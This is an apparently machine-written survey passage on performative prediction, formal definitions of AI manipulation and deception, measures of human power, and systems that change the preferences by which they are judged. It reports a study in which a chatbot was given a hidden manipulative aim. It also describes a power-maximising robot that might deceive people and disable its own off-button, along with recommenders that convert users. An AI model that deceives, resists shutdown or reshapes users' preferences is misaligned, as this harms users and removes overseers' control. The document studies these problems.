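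Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the training rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out some practices that look harmless, such as releasing several versions of a forecaster and keeping whichever proves most accurate. A version that made its users more predictable would have an advantage, even if nobody had intended this.

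Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training data about equally well, and the second is a cap on how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and the cap 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that the product is small but have not measured it, and they describe a key stage of the pipeline, which separates facts from claims, only by the requirements it must meet. The result also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it would not rule out a single biased estimate about one founder.

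### Learning by repeated retraining

Most forecasters don't know how people would react to every possible announcement. They commonly publish a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to those data and publish that. The fixed points of this process, the models that retraining returns unchanged, are called performatively stable.

Whether the process settles depends on ρ = Lβ/α. L measures how far the data shift when the published model changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the model during retraining. α measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best value, which limits how far the pull can move it. If the published model changes by one unit, the retrained model changes by at most ρ units.

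Suppose a radio station forecasts how far the number of cars crossing a bridge will be above or below normal, and drivers respond in the opposite direction. The station uses squared error, so α and β are both 1. Its first forecast is 10 cars above normal, and each day after that it forecasts the previous day's result.

| Drivers' response to a forecast x | ρ | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
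|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8x | 0.8 | 10 | −8 | 6.4 | −5.1 | 4.1 |
| −x | 1 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| −1.2x | 1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

The forecasts converge to 0 with −0.8x, alternate for ever with −x, and swing ever more widely with −1.2x, but a forecast of 0 would come true in all three cases. Even with −1.2x, the forecasts converge if the station moves only halfway from its old forecast to the new figure, announcing 10, then −1, then 0.1. Retraining can therefore fail even when a stable forecast exists and is easy to find.

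"Performative Prediction" (2020), which founded the field, proved that if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the feedback strength ρ is below 1, retraining always converges and there is only one stable model. The founder's problem of several equilibria therefore can't arise under those conditions. In her example, a small change in the announcement near the threshold of 0.8 changes the outcome by about 1.17 times as much, so ρ must be above 1.

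### Several learners at once

Several companies may retrain their models on data that all of them influence. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace ρ with a table that records how strongly each company's model can change each of the others. They then calculate the table's spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in the long run as it passes round the network. If the spectral radius is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single equilibrium.

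This can hold even when one link is strong. Suppose a one-unit change in bank A's credit model moves bank B's by two units, while a one-unit change in B's moves A's by 0.3. A disturbance of 10 in A becomes 20 in B, then 6 in A, then 12 in B, then 3.6 in A. The spectral radius is about 0.77, the square root of 2 × 0.3.

Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a spectral radius of 1 as a phase transition, but their evidence for what happens above it is weaker. They construct an example with spectral radius 1 + ε in which every learner's total loss grows in proportion to time. This growth is guaranteed for at most 1/(2ε) rounds, which is 50 rounds when the radius is 1.01. The learners have to infer from very noisy signals whether a hidden influence is positive or negative, and they often guess wrong until they have seen enough signals. The same calculation gives the same loss if the feedback is removed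 and the noise is kept. The example therefore shows that noisy signals slow learning, but it doesn't establish a barrier that begins at 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro also caution that exceeding 1 does not by itself show that a system is unstable.

### Stable models that exist but are hard to find

A station forecasting one number can search for a fixed point by bisection, but a modern model may have millions of adjustable numbers. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether any method could always find a stable model quickly when ρ is 1 or more. They proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1.

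PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding one may take a very long time. Imagine a building with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, each with at most one way in and at most one way out. A visitor starts in a room with a way out but no way in. Her route can never loop back, because some room would then need an extra way in. Since the number of rooms is finite, she must eventually reach one with no way out. A short program computes where the door out of each room leads, but no known general method finds the end of such a route without an impossibly long search.

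PPAD is the class of problems that translate efficiently into a search of this kind. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so a fast method for one complete problem would solve them all quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete. Researchers have looked for a fast general method for decades and have not found one. Most doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

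The result holds even with squared error and data that shift in proportion to the model. The value of ρ at which hard cases occur depends on the precision required. For a tolerance of 0.001, by Anagnostides and colleagues' measure, it is about 1.07. A fast method exists if ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough multiple of the tolerance, so the boundary between easy and hard cases is narrow.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about people's reactions only by trying a model and seeing what retraining would return, then for some reaction functions the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters.

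These are practical barriers, since the stable models exist and unlimited computing power would find them. They also concern the worst case, because the proofs build reaction functions that encode hard puzzles. Real people's reactions may be much more regular. In standard strategic classification, where people adjust their details to get a better result from a classifier, Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model and suspect that it may be easier.

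Heitzig's sets can also require a lot of computation. He approximates them by shapes from a fixed finite list, which guarantees that the search stops. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search takes at most about 108,000 steps for an answer about one quantity and about 288 billion for an answer about three. The actual number of steps may be far smaller, but each step also has to cover people's reactions to every part of the current answer.

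### How can the same problem be easy?

The hardness result is compatible with Perdomo's efficient method, whose forecasts are also stable under suitable tests, because his method meets a weaker requirement. The forecaster may randomise, and only the average errors have to be small.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. Such mixtures are easy to find using a no-regret algorithm, which is a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. As in Perdomo's method, the forecaster publishes the algorithm's current model each day for T days, then chooses one of the T models at random for future use. On the recorded data, no fixed model beats the published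 ones by more than Regret(T)/T on average, where Regret(T) is the most by which the algorithm's total loss can exceed that of any fixed model. As T grows, the recorded data also come closer on average to the data expected from these models, so the mixture is nearly stable, however people react.

On the contrarian bridge, where everyone drives if the forecast is below 0.5 and nobody drives otherwise, a station that retrains only on the previous day's traffic announces 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, with a squared error of 1 every day. If it instead starts at 0 and then announces the average of all past traffic, which is a no-regret method for squared error, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. After 1,000 days its average squared error is about 0.253, compared with 0.25 for the best single forecast in hindsight. The mixture of these forecasts is therefore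 nearly stable, even though no single forecast is stable.

| | Anagnostides and colleagues | Perdomo | Farina and Perdomo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they look for | One stable model | A random mixture of forecasting rules | A random mixture of models |
| What people's reactions can change | Any of the data | Only the outcomes | Any of the data |
| How people may react | Without jumps, with ρ just above 1 | In any way | In any way |
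| What has to hold | No other model does better on the data this one brings about | Errors cancel on average, on each chosen test | No single model does better on average on the data the mixture brings about |
| Difficulty | Probably no fast general method | Fast for many sets of tests | Fast for common losses, such as squared error |

Computation becomes easier because one is allowed to randomise and to judge the mixture as a whole. Stronger assumptions about the public can't be the reason, since the hardness result assumes better-behaved people than the efficiency results do. Game theory has a similar contrast. Nash equilibria are probably hard to find in general, but simple learning methods quickly lead players to a looser kind of equilibrium, in which their choices may be correlated, as drivers' choices are at a traffic light.

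A mixture has the same drawback for verdicts as the official's coin toss. If a regulator drew a definition of manipulation at random for each case, two companies could do the same thing to their users and receive opposite verdicts. Most legal systems would aim to apply one definition to both, and the efficiency results do not guarantee a way to find one.

A fast method also doesn't single out an equilibrium. Suppose an oracle advises many startups like the founder's and retrains on how they fare. Retraining leads it to 0.1 if its initial forecast is 0.4, but to 0.9 if it starts at 0.85. The initial forecast therefore determines how many of the startups survive, and the engineer who set it may not have known that it would.

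## Do game-theoretic and causal definitions capture manipulation and autonomy?

A regulator can't look for the equilibrium of a rule against manipulation until she has a rule. Researchers have built candidate definitions from incentives, causal diagrams, game theory and measures of what a person is able to achieve. We can try them on four cases:

- The lie: Bob tells Ahmed that a button turns on a light. It really opens a gate that Bob wants to drive through, and Ahmed presses it.
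- The new desire: Bob tells no lies, but spends a year getting Ahmed to love pressing the button.
- The prosecutor: a prosecutor who never lies designs his investigations to win as many convictions as he can.
- The tutor: a pupil asks a program to improve her maths, and it chooses the order of her exercises accordingly.

Most people would call the first two manipulation and would not object to the tutor. They may disagree about the prosecutor.

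### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues collected four ingredients of manipulation from earlier accounts: the system has an incentive to influence people, it intends to do so, the influence is covert, and it does harm. They don't commit to one combination, but the strictest definition would require all four.

A causal influence diagram can show what incentives a system has. The diagram has a node for each decision the system makes, each important fact about the world and each quantity that its training rewards, with arrows showing what affects what. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path of arrows runs from its decisions through that fact to its reward. In the case of the lie, a path runs from Bob's words through Ahmed's belief to the open gate. But a path also runs from the tutor's choice of exercises through the pupil's understanding to the tutor's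 reward, so some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues reply that a tutor without this incentive would be useless, and that people can consent to influence.

They also concede that it is often unclear which nodes to draw, since a system may not represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately. Manipulative behaviour also doesn't require an incentive, since a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by an extraordinary fluke.

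"Intent" here means that we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One possible test is to change the situation so that the system's usual behaviour no longer influences the person. If the system finds another way to influence them, it was probably planning to. Several stricter definitions require us to know what the system expects to happen, which is hard to determine for a language model. But if we drop intent from the definition, a system counts as manipulative even if it sends one harmful message by accident while trying things out.

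Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. On this account, someone who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who is aware but doesn't assent has been coerced. The teenager who nags a parent for a phone is therefore not manipulating the parent, although he is on the pressure account. Because people may misreport what they noticed, researchers could instead test how well people can predict what the system will do.

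An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by building the incentive and the concealment into the system. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave a chatbot a hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The chatbot scored 100 points if a person chose that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. The researchers could be certain of the incentive and the concealment because they wrote them, but nobody has the same certainty about a commercial recommender.

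To measure harm, one can ask whether the person would have been better off overall without the action. For a recommender, this requires deciding whether "without" means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Carroll and colleagues admit that this choice can conceal value judgements. If Ahmed loses his job because of his new hobby, the harm is clear. If the hobby only replaces an equally harmless one, the strict definition doesn't count Bob's campaign as manipulation, however stealthy it was.

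More recent definitions combine the same elements in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires the influencer to deliberately circumvent or degrade a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as "often" covert, so covertness is typical but not required. Both rely on the disputed idea of bypassing someone's reason.

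### Deception in causal games

Deception is easier to define, because we can compare what the victim believes with the facts. A structural causal game is a causal influence diagram with several players, plus equations for how each variable depends on the variables that affect it. We can change one variable and work out what would have followed. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces these games to earlier diagrams that could compactly represent games with far too many possible sequences of moves to write out.

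Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, used structural causal games to define deception. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if:

1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
2. the listener believes the claim, and it is false;
3. the speaker does not believe the claim.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that, under these definitions, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the alternative would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed. Suppose the open gate is worth £10 to Bob. If he lies, Ahmed presses the button and Bob gains £10. If he keeps quiet, he gains nothing. But if Ahmed were certain to press the button anyway, keeping quiet would be as good as lying, so the press was Bob's reason for lying and he intended it. The creaking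 gate also wakes a dog. Bob would still prefer to lie if the dog were certain to wake anyway, so he didn't intend to wake it.

Ward and colleagues also define belief through behaviour. Ahmed believes that the button works the light if he acts as he would after seeing that it does, and would act differently after seeing that it doesn't. We therefore don't have to trust what Bob or a chatbot says about their intentions. To check those intentions, we can rerun a program with an outcome guaranteed, though we can't do this with a person like Ahmed.

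This definition counts the lie as deception, but not what the tutor does. It also doesn't count Bob as deceiving Ahmed in the case of the new desire, because Ahmed believes nothing false. A definition of deception need not cover that case, since Carroll and colleagues regard deception as only one kind of manipulation.

Other definitions leave out intent. Kenton and colleagues adapt theirs from biologists who study animal signals. An agent deceives a person if its signal's usual meaning is false, she responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true, and her response benefits the agent. Withholding a signal counts as well. The benefit condition separates deception from error, since a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong usually gains nothing by it. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception similarly, by whether a signal systematically produces false beliefs that change people's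 actions in the signaller's favour. Suppose a sales program has copied false claims from the internet, and its reward goes up when customers believe them. Even if it didn't make the claims in order to get customers to buy, it deceives them by these definitions, though not by Ward and colleagues' definition.

One can also measure deception by its result. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called belief misalignment, which is how far a listener's beliefs are from the facts after the speaker has spoken. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of one. The seller misleads her if his remarks raise this to 90 per cent, and informs her if they lower it to 10 per cent. An earlier measure, which recorded only the size of the change, gives 0.4 in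 both cases, whereas belief misalignment gives 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their measure matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried. They estimate that language models given apparently harmless instructions deceived the listener in about 26 per cent of turns. The listener in these conversations was also a language model. Where they need an explicit model of how listeners update their beliefs, they assume a naive listener who believes almost any stated fact. Real house buyers discount what sellers tell them, so the same sentence may mislead one buyer and not another.

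### A prosecutor who never lies

A listener who knows exactly how far to trust a speaker can still serve the speaker's purposes. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He chooses how to investigate, but he must report every result truthfully, and the judge knows which method he chose.

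Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty:

1. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the probability of guilt is 0.3 for everyone, and the judge acquits them all.
2. If he uses a perfect test, she convicts the 30 who are guilty.
3. Instead, he chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, which is 30 of the 70.
4. The test flags 60 people, half of them guilty. The judge knows this, so she gives each of them a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5 and convicts. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.
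5. The prosecutor can't do better than 60 convictions. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, or she would not convict them, and only 30 are guilty.

(If the judge would acquit when the odds are exactly even, a test that flags 29 innocent people still wins 59 convictions.)

Out of 100 defendants, the judge correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is right in 70 cases. Without any investigation, she would acquit everyone and also be right in 70 cases. The prosecutor's evidence therefore makes her no more accurate, although it leads to twice as many convictions as a perfect test would. Whether it harms her depends on whether we compare it with no evidence or with a perfect test, but it clearly harms the 30 innocent people she convicts.

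The prosecutor isn't manipulating the judge under the strict version of Carroll and colleagues' definition, because he conceals nothing from her. He isn't manipulating her under Kenton and colleagues' definition either, because she reasons perfectly well, has no faulty mental state and is under no pressure.

Belief misalignment falls on average after the test but rises for the innocent people whom the judge convicts. Before the test, her estimate of 0.3 is 0.7 away from the truth for each guilty defendant and 0.3 away for each innocent one, an average of 0.42. After the test, it is 0.5 away for the 60 people flagged and exactly right for the others, an average of 0.30. For the 30 innocent people she convicts, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.5. A listener who knows how a test works and updates correctly can never end up further from the truth on average. If her estimate is b, the average gap is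 2b(1 − b), and evidence that spreads her estimates out around the same mean cannot increase it. A definition based on average error will therefore never class this kind of persuasion as deception.

Ward and colleagues' definition seems to give the opposite answer. When the judge convicts an innocent man, she acts as she would if she had seen him commit the crime, and she would have acquitted him if she had seen that he was innocent. By the behavioural test, she believes he is guilty, even though she thinks the chance of guilt is only 50%. Her belief is false, the prosecutor intended the conviction, and nothing in his behaviour shows that he believes the man is guilty. Read literally, the definition implies that he deceives her about each of the 30. A version that used degrees of belief could avoid this conclusion.

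If the prosecutor could hide his method, and the judge wrongly believed that the test flagged only the guilty, the prosecutor could flag everyone and win all 100 cases. With a public method he wins 40 fewer, but still 30 more than he would with a perfect test. A definition of manipulation that requires covertness covers the hidden method, but not the advantage he keeps when everyone knows what he is doing. Anyone who finds that advantage manipulative has to object to how he chose the evidence.

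### When covertness depends on what people expect

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows the prosecutor's method. In ordinary life, people's expectations depend on their experience and on the rules they think others follow. Suppose a regulator forbids online shops to steer customers covertly, and counts steering as covert to the degree that customers don't expect it. If customers trust the rule, they stop expecting to be steered, so any steering would be covert and illegal. If they assume that every shop steers them, no steering is covert and the rule permits it. Whether steering counts as covert therefore depends on what customers expect, which depends partly on whether they know the definition.

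In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff can depend on people's beliefs as well as their actions. For example, a man who wants to surprise his wife with flowers gets a lower payoff if she expects them. An equilibrium of such a game is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone's beliefs match what the players do. Geanakoplos and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many actions, can choose among them at random, and has payoffs that change continuously with beliefs. Like the argument about election forecasts, the proof relies on a fixed point.

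The regulator's rule makes the shops' situation a psychological game. Suppose a shop earns £4 by steering a customer. Let e be the probability that customers give to being steered, so that the covertness of steering is 1 − e, and let the fine be £10 times the covertness. A shop then gains by steering if 4 is greater than 10(1 − e), which happens when e is above 0.6. There are three equilibria:

- Customers expect no steering. The fine would be £10, so no shop steers.
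- Customers are certain that they will be steered. There is no fine, so every shop steers.
- Customers expect steering 60 per cent of the time. The fine is £4, so shops gain nothing either way and can steer 60 per cent of the time.

The loop therefore doesn't make the concept of covertness inconsistent. But under the law, no steering counts as covert in the first or second equilibrium, although in the second every customer is steered on every visit. As with the founder's startup, something other than consistency has to determine which equilibrium people end up in. A definition under which shops comply with the law because their customers have become cynical is also inadequate, unless one thinks steering is harmless once people expect it.

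Some influence works only if people don't expect it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) models a deceiver who gives the victim false beliefs about what kind of player the deceiver is, and treats avoiding detection as critical to any deceptive move. Suppose there is no fine, but a shop gains £4 by steering an unsuspecting customer and loses £4 by steering one who expects it and walks out. If e is the probability that a customer expects steering, the average gain is 4 − 8e, so shops steer if e is below 0.5 and stop if it is above. The only equilibrium is for shops to steer on half of all visits, at random.

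A customer in this market knows exactly how often shops steer her, but never knows whether a shop is steering her on a particular visit. She is covertly steered on half her visits if covertness means ignorance of the particular instance, but on none of them if it means ignorance of the general practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They list several things a person may not know about a system, including how it makes decisions and whether it is operating at all, and say it isn't clear which of them matter. We can use an equilibrium to work out how often people will be steered, but not to decide which kind of ignorance makes steering manipulative.

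### Measuring a person's power

We could measure what the influenced person is still able to do, instead of classifying what the influencer does. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world, or roughly the most that one could learn about her choice from the outcome. Suppose a woman must leave a hall through one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If somebody bricks up two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit, and if all the doors lead to the same room, it is 0.

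An assistant could try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing her goals. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this can reduce another person's empowerment. For example, an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager leaves her colleagues with fewer choices. In simulated grid worlds, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower one user and compared the effect on a bystander with that of a reference assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The manager's colleagues and the bystander lose some control, but nobody has manipulated them, so a loss of power is not enough to show manipulation.

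Yang and colleagues base their measure on what people actually do, instead of taking the maximum over everything they could do. If Ahmed loves the button so much that he always presses it, his actions no longer vary, and his score falls to 0. By the original measure, he still has 1 bit, because he could leave the button alone. A score of 0 doesn't show that someone has been brainwashed, because a man who always keeps his promises would get the same score.

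Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person can achieve. For each possible goal, let C be the probability that she would achieve it if it were her goal, given what she knows and how other people behave. Her power in bits is

log₂ Σ C^ζ

where Σ adds up the terms for all her possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, for which they favour 2. Someone who can have either soup or salad for certain has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Now suppose she has to choose between two closed boxes. One contains soup or salad with equal probability, and the other contains pasta or rice with equal probability. Whichever of the four dishes she wants, she has a 50 per cent chance of getting it, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Klyubin's empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't register that she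 can no longer rely on getting what she wants.

A second paper by Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives this formula from axioms. The formula adds up the goals separately because how well a person can achieve one goal should not affect how we compare situations that differ only in the others. The exponent is greater than 1 because a reliable option should count for more than several doubtful ones. The logarithm makes power over unrelated matters add up. For example, a choice among four meals is worth 2 bits, a choice between two films is worth 1 bit, and a choice among the eight combinations is worth 3 bits.

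The measure also allows for human mistakes, so having too many options can reduce a person's power. For example, if someone has k options, she might pick the one she wants with probability e²/(e² + k − 1), where e is about 2.718, which falls as k grows.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

A company that hides the "cancel" button among 20 menu entries reduces its customers' power, but Klyubin's measure would count each extra entry as a gain in power.

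Bob's lie also reduces Ahmed's power. If the only two goals are that the gate opens and that it stays shut, Ahmed's power is 1 bit when he knows what the button does, because he can achieve either goal. If he thinks the button works the light, he leaves it alone whichever goal he has, so he can achieve only the second and his power is 0.

When Bob gives Ahmed a new desire, the effect on Ahmed's measured power depends on how Ahmed would act if he wanted something else. If he has sincerely come to love opening the gate but would leave the button alone if he wanted the gate shut, his power is still 1 bit, so the measure doesn't detect the change. If he has become addicted and would press the button half the time even when he wanted the gate shut, his power falls to log₂(1² + 0.5²), or about 0.32 bits.

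Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of human power to ignore people's actual goals, because these change and are hard to identify. A recommender that is rewarded for pleasing its users can increase its reward by changing what they want. If a system is instead rewarded for its users' power, merely replacing one wish with another neither raises nor lowers its reward.

In a simple simulation, a robot trained to increase a person's power learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way, without ever guessing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power using a formula that gives the most weight to those who have the least. At one suggested setting, if two people each have 1 bit of power (a choice between two options), no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's last choice. This would prevent the assistant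 from removing a bystander's last remaining freedom for the manager's convenience.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might still deceive people. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will save water only if he thinks the other is saving it. If both are wasting it, the robot could tell each that the other is saving. Both would then start to save and could achieve more of their goals. The robot would also be likely to disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help if the button were pressed. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they happen only when they increase total power as measured by the formula. But that defence works only if the formula captures everything that matters about autonomy. To address the deception, they also suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other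 differ from its own model of how they behave.

The measure is circular because the robot's behaviour depends on what it predicts people will do, and people respond to the robot. In the 2025 version, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the equations describing people's behaviour have a solution, but there can be more than one if the same situation can recur. The 2026 version assumes that no situation recurs, so one can calculate everything backwards from the end. This makes the definition consistent, but the assumption doesn't hold for a person who faces the same shop every morning.

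### When the goals themselves change

Byrnes objects that game theory tends to take people's final goals as given, and so has no useful way to tell good changes in those goals from bad ones. He also objects to the idea that we recognise an agent when we can predict what it will achieve but not how, because a brainwashed person can still be an effective agent. A man whom an AI system has brainwashed into wanting only paper clips may carry out an ingenious plan to make them. He is still an agent by that test, although most people would say that he had lost his autonomy.

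The four cases show how far these objections reach. "Yes" means that the definition finds manipulation, deception or a loss of power.

| | The lie | The new desire | The prosecutor | The tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, all four ingredients | Yes, if it harms Ahmed | Only if it is covert and harms Ahmed | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, manipulation | Yes | Only if the desire is "faulty" or bypassed his reason | No | No |
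| Ward and colleagues, deception | Yes | No | Apparently, for the innocent people convicted | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | Yes | No | Not on average | No |
| Heitzig and Potham, loss of power | Yes | Only if it is a compulsion | Not for the judge | No |

The objection about goals defeats Ward and colleagues' definition and belief misalignment only if we treat them as definitions of manipulation in general. Bayesian persuasion has the same limit, because the prosecutor changes what the judge believes about defendants but not how much she minds convicting an innocent one. The limit also applies to psychological games. What players want in these games can vary with what they believe, but the rule that connects payoffs to beliefs is fixed. If Bob changes that rule for Ahmed, we can use the theory to predict what Ahmed will do next, but not to decide whether Bob wronged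 him. Economists have models in which preferences change, but judging those changes requires a further standard.

The example of the brainwashed man shows that empowerment and human power are incomplete definitions of autonomy. He may control more of the world than he did before, and his power has not fallen as long as he would still pursue other goals competently if he had them. These measures can show whether a person has the means to act on her wishes, but they leave out authenticity, the requirement that the wishes be her own.

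Neither objection defeats a definition based on covertness, which applies to changes in desire as easily as to changes in belief. But suppose Bob waits until the year is over and then tells Ahmed everything he did. Ahmed would have refused a year earlier, but he approves now because he loves the button. Since he is aware of the influence and assents to it, it would count as persuasion under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, unless his assent isn't "meaningful" because Bob produced it.

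## What if the influence changes the preferences by which it is judged?

Whether Ahmed's assent counts depends on whether we judge it by his preferences before Bob's campaign or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full formal statement of this problem. The paper's model can represent each possible answer to whose preferences count, and we can then calculate what a system that followed that answer would do.

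### A model in which the judge can change

The usual model of a system that acts step by step is a Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

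Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
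- T gives the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, which score any step as a person in that cognitive state would.

Each of a person's cognitive states has a score for every step, including steps that happen while she is in a different state. For example, both when sober and when drunk, a woman has views about what her friends should do when she is drunk and wants her car keys.

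A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if no other policy has a higher expected total score under R_θ. A model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. If the woman wants her friends to keep the keys both when she is sober and when she is drunk, the model is not ambiguous, however much else about her changes.

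Treating θ as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, does not remove the ambiguity. We still have to choose what score the function gives to a step on which two cognitive states disagree. Using the score from her cognitive state at the time is only one of the contested answers.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example concerns a user called Bob, who is on the receiving end this time. Each day, a system either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a day without it returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the system's actions differently in each state:

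| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The optimal policy under natural Bob's scores is never to show him the material, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, whereas the optimal policy under influenced Bob's scores is always to show it. No policy is optimal under both, so the model is normatively ambiguous.

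A system that maximises *real-time reward* scores each day by the preferences Bob has that day. The first day of conspiracy theories scores −100, because natural Bob still judges it, but influenced Bob gives each later day 100. Over ten days the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Over two days, leaving him alone scores higher, with 20 compared with 0, but over three or more days converting him does.

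If natural Bob objected more strongly, converting him would only take longer to become worthwhile. If he scored the first day at −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total reward over 113 days or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for irreversible changes. If the average daily reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by exaggerating his objection in proportion to the length of the plan, but influenced Bob could exaggerate too, and each could keep outdoing the other.

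Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The paper's examples are small invented models, with no data on real users.

A system that maximises *initial reward* scores all ten days by Bob's preferences at the start. If he starts out natural, it leaves him alone, which seems right. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy theories every day. If by chance he stops wanting them, the system draws him back in, because it still scores each day by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for new scores from time to time may not help, since a locked-in Bob will still favour conspiracy theories.

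They also reason through a cooking video game in which a player enjoys a job more each time he does it. At first he likes only serving finished dishes. A robot partner that maximises his initial reward has a reason to keep him from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case he comes to enjoy it. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to get him to like adding onions, because each dish needs three and he would have more to enjoy. It might block the plates until he gives in and starts adding onions.

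Some people want to stop their future selves from acting on different preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. When he asks for her consent in middle age, she has to choose between what he asked of her as a young man and what he is asking now.

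### Eight ways to choose the judge

Real-time reward and initial reward are two of the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. In this table, "the natural course" means how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Influence it encourages or forbids | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person's at that step | Encourages changes that make later steps score higher | Converts Bob |
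| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Encourages turning her into a judge who approves of what happened | Converts Bob, even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Gives no credit for a more easily pleased judge, but allows changes that serve the original wishes | Locks preferences in, and may leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | At each step, those she would have had on the natural course | Lets her judge develop, but only as it would have anyway | Can't improve on the natural course, and may still push her off it |
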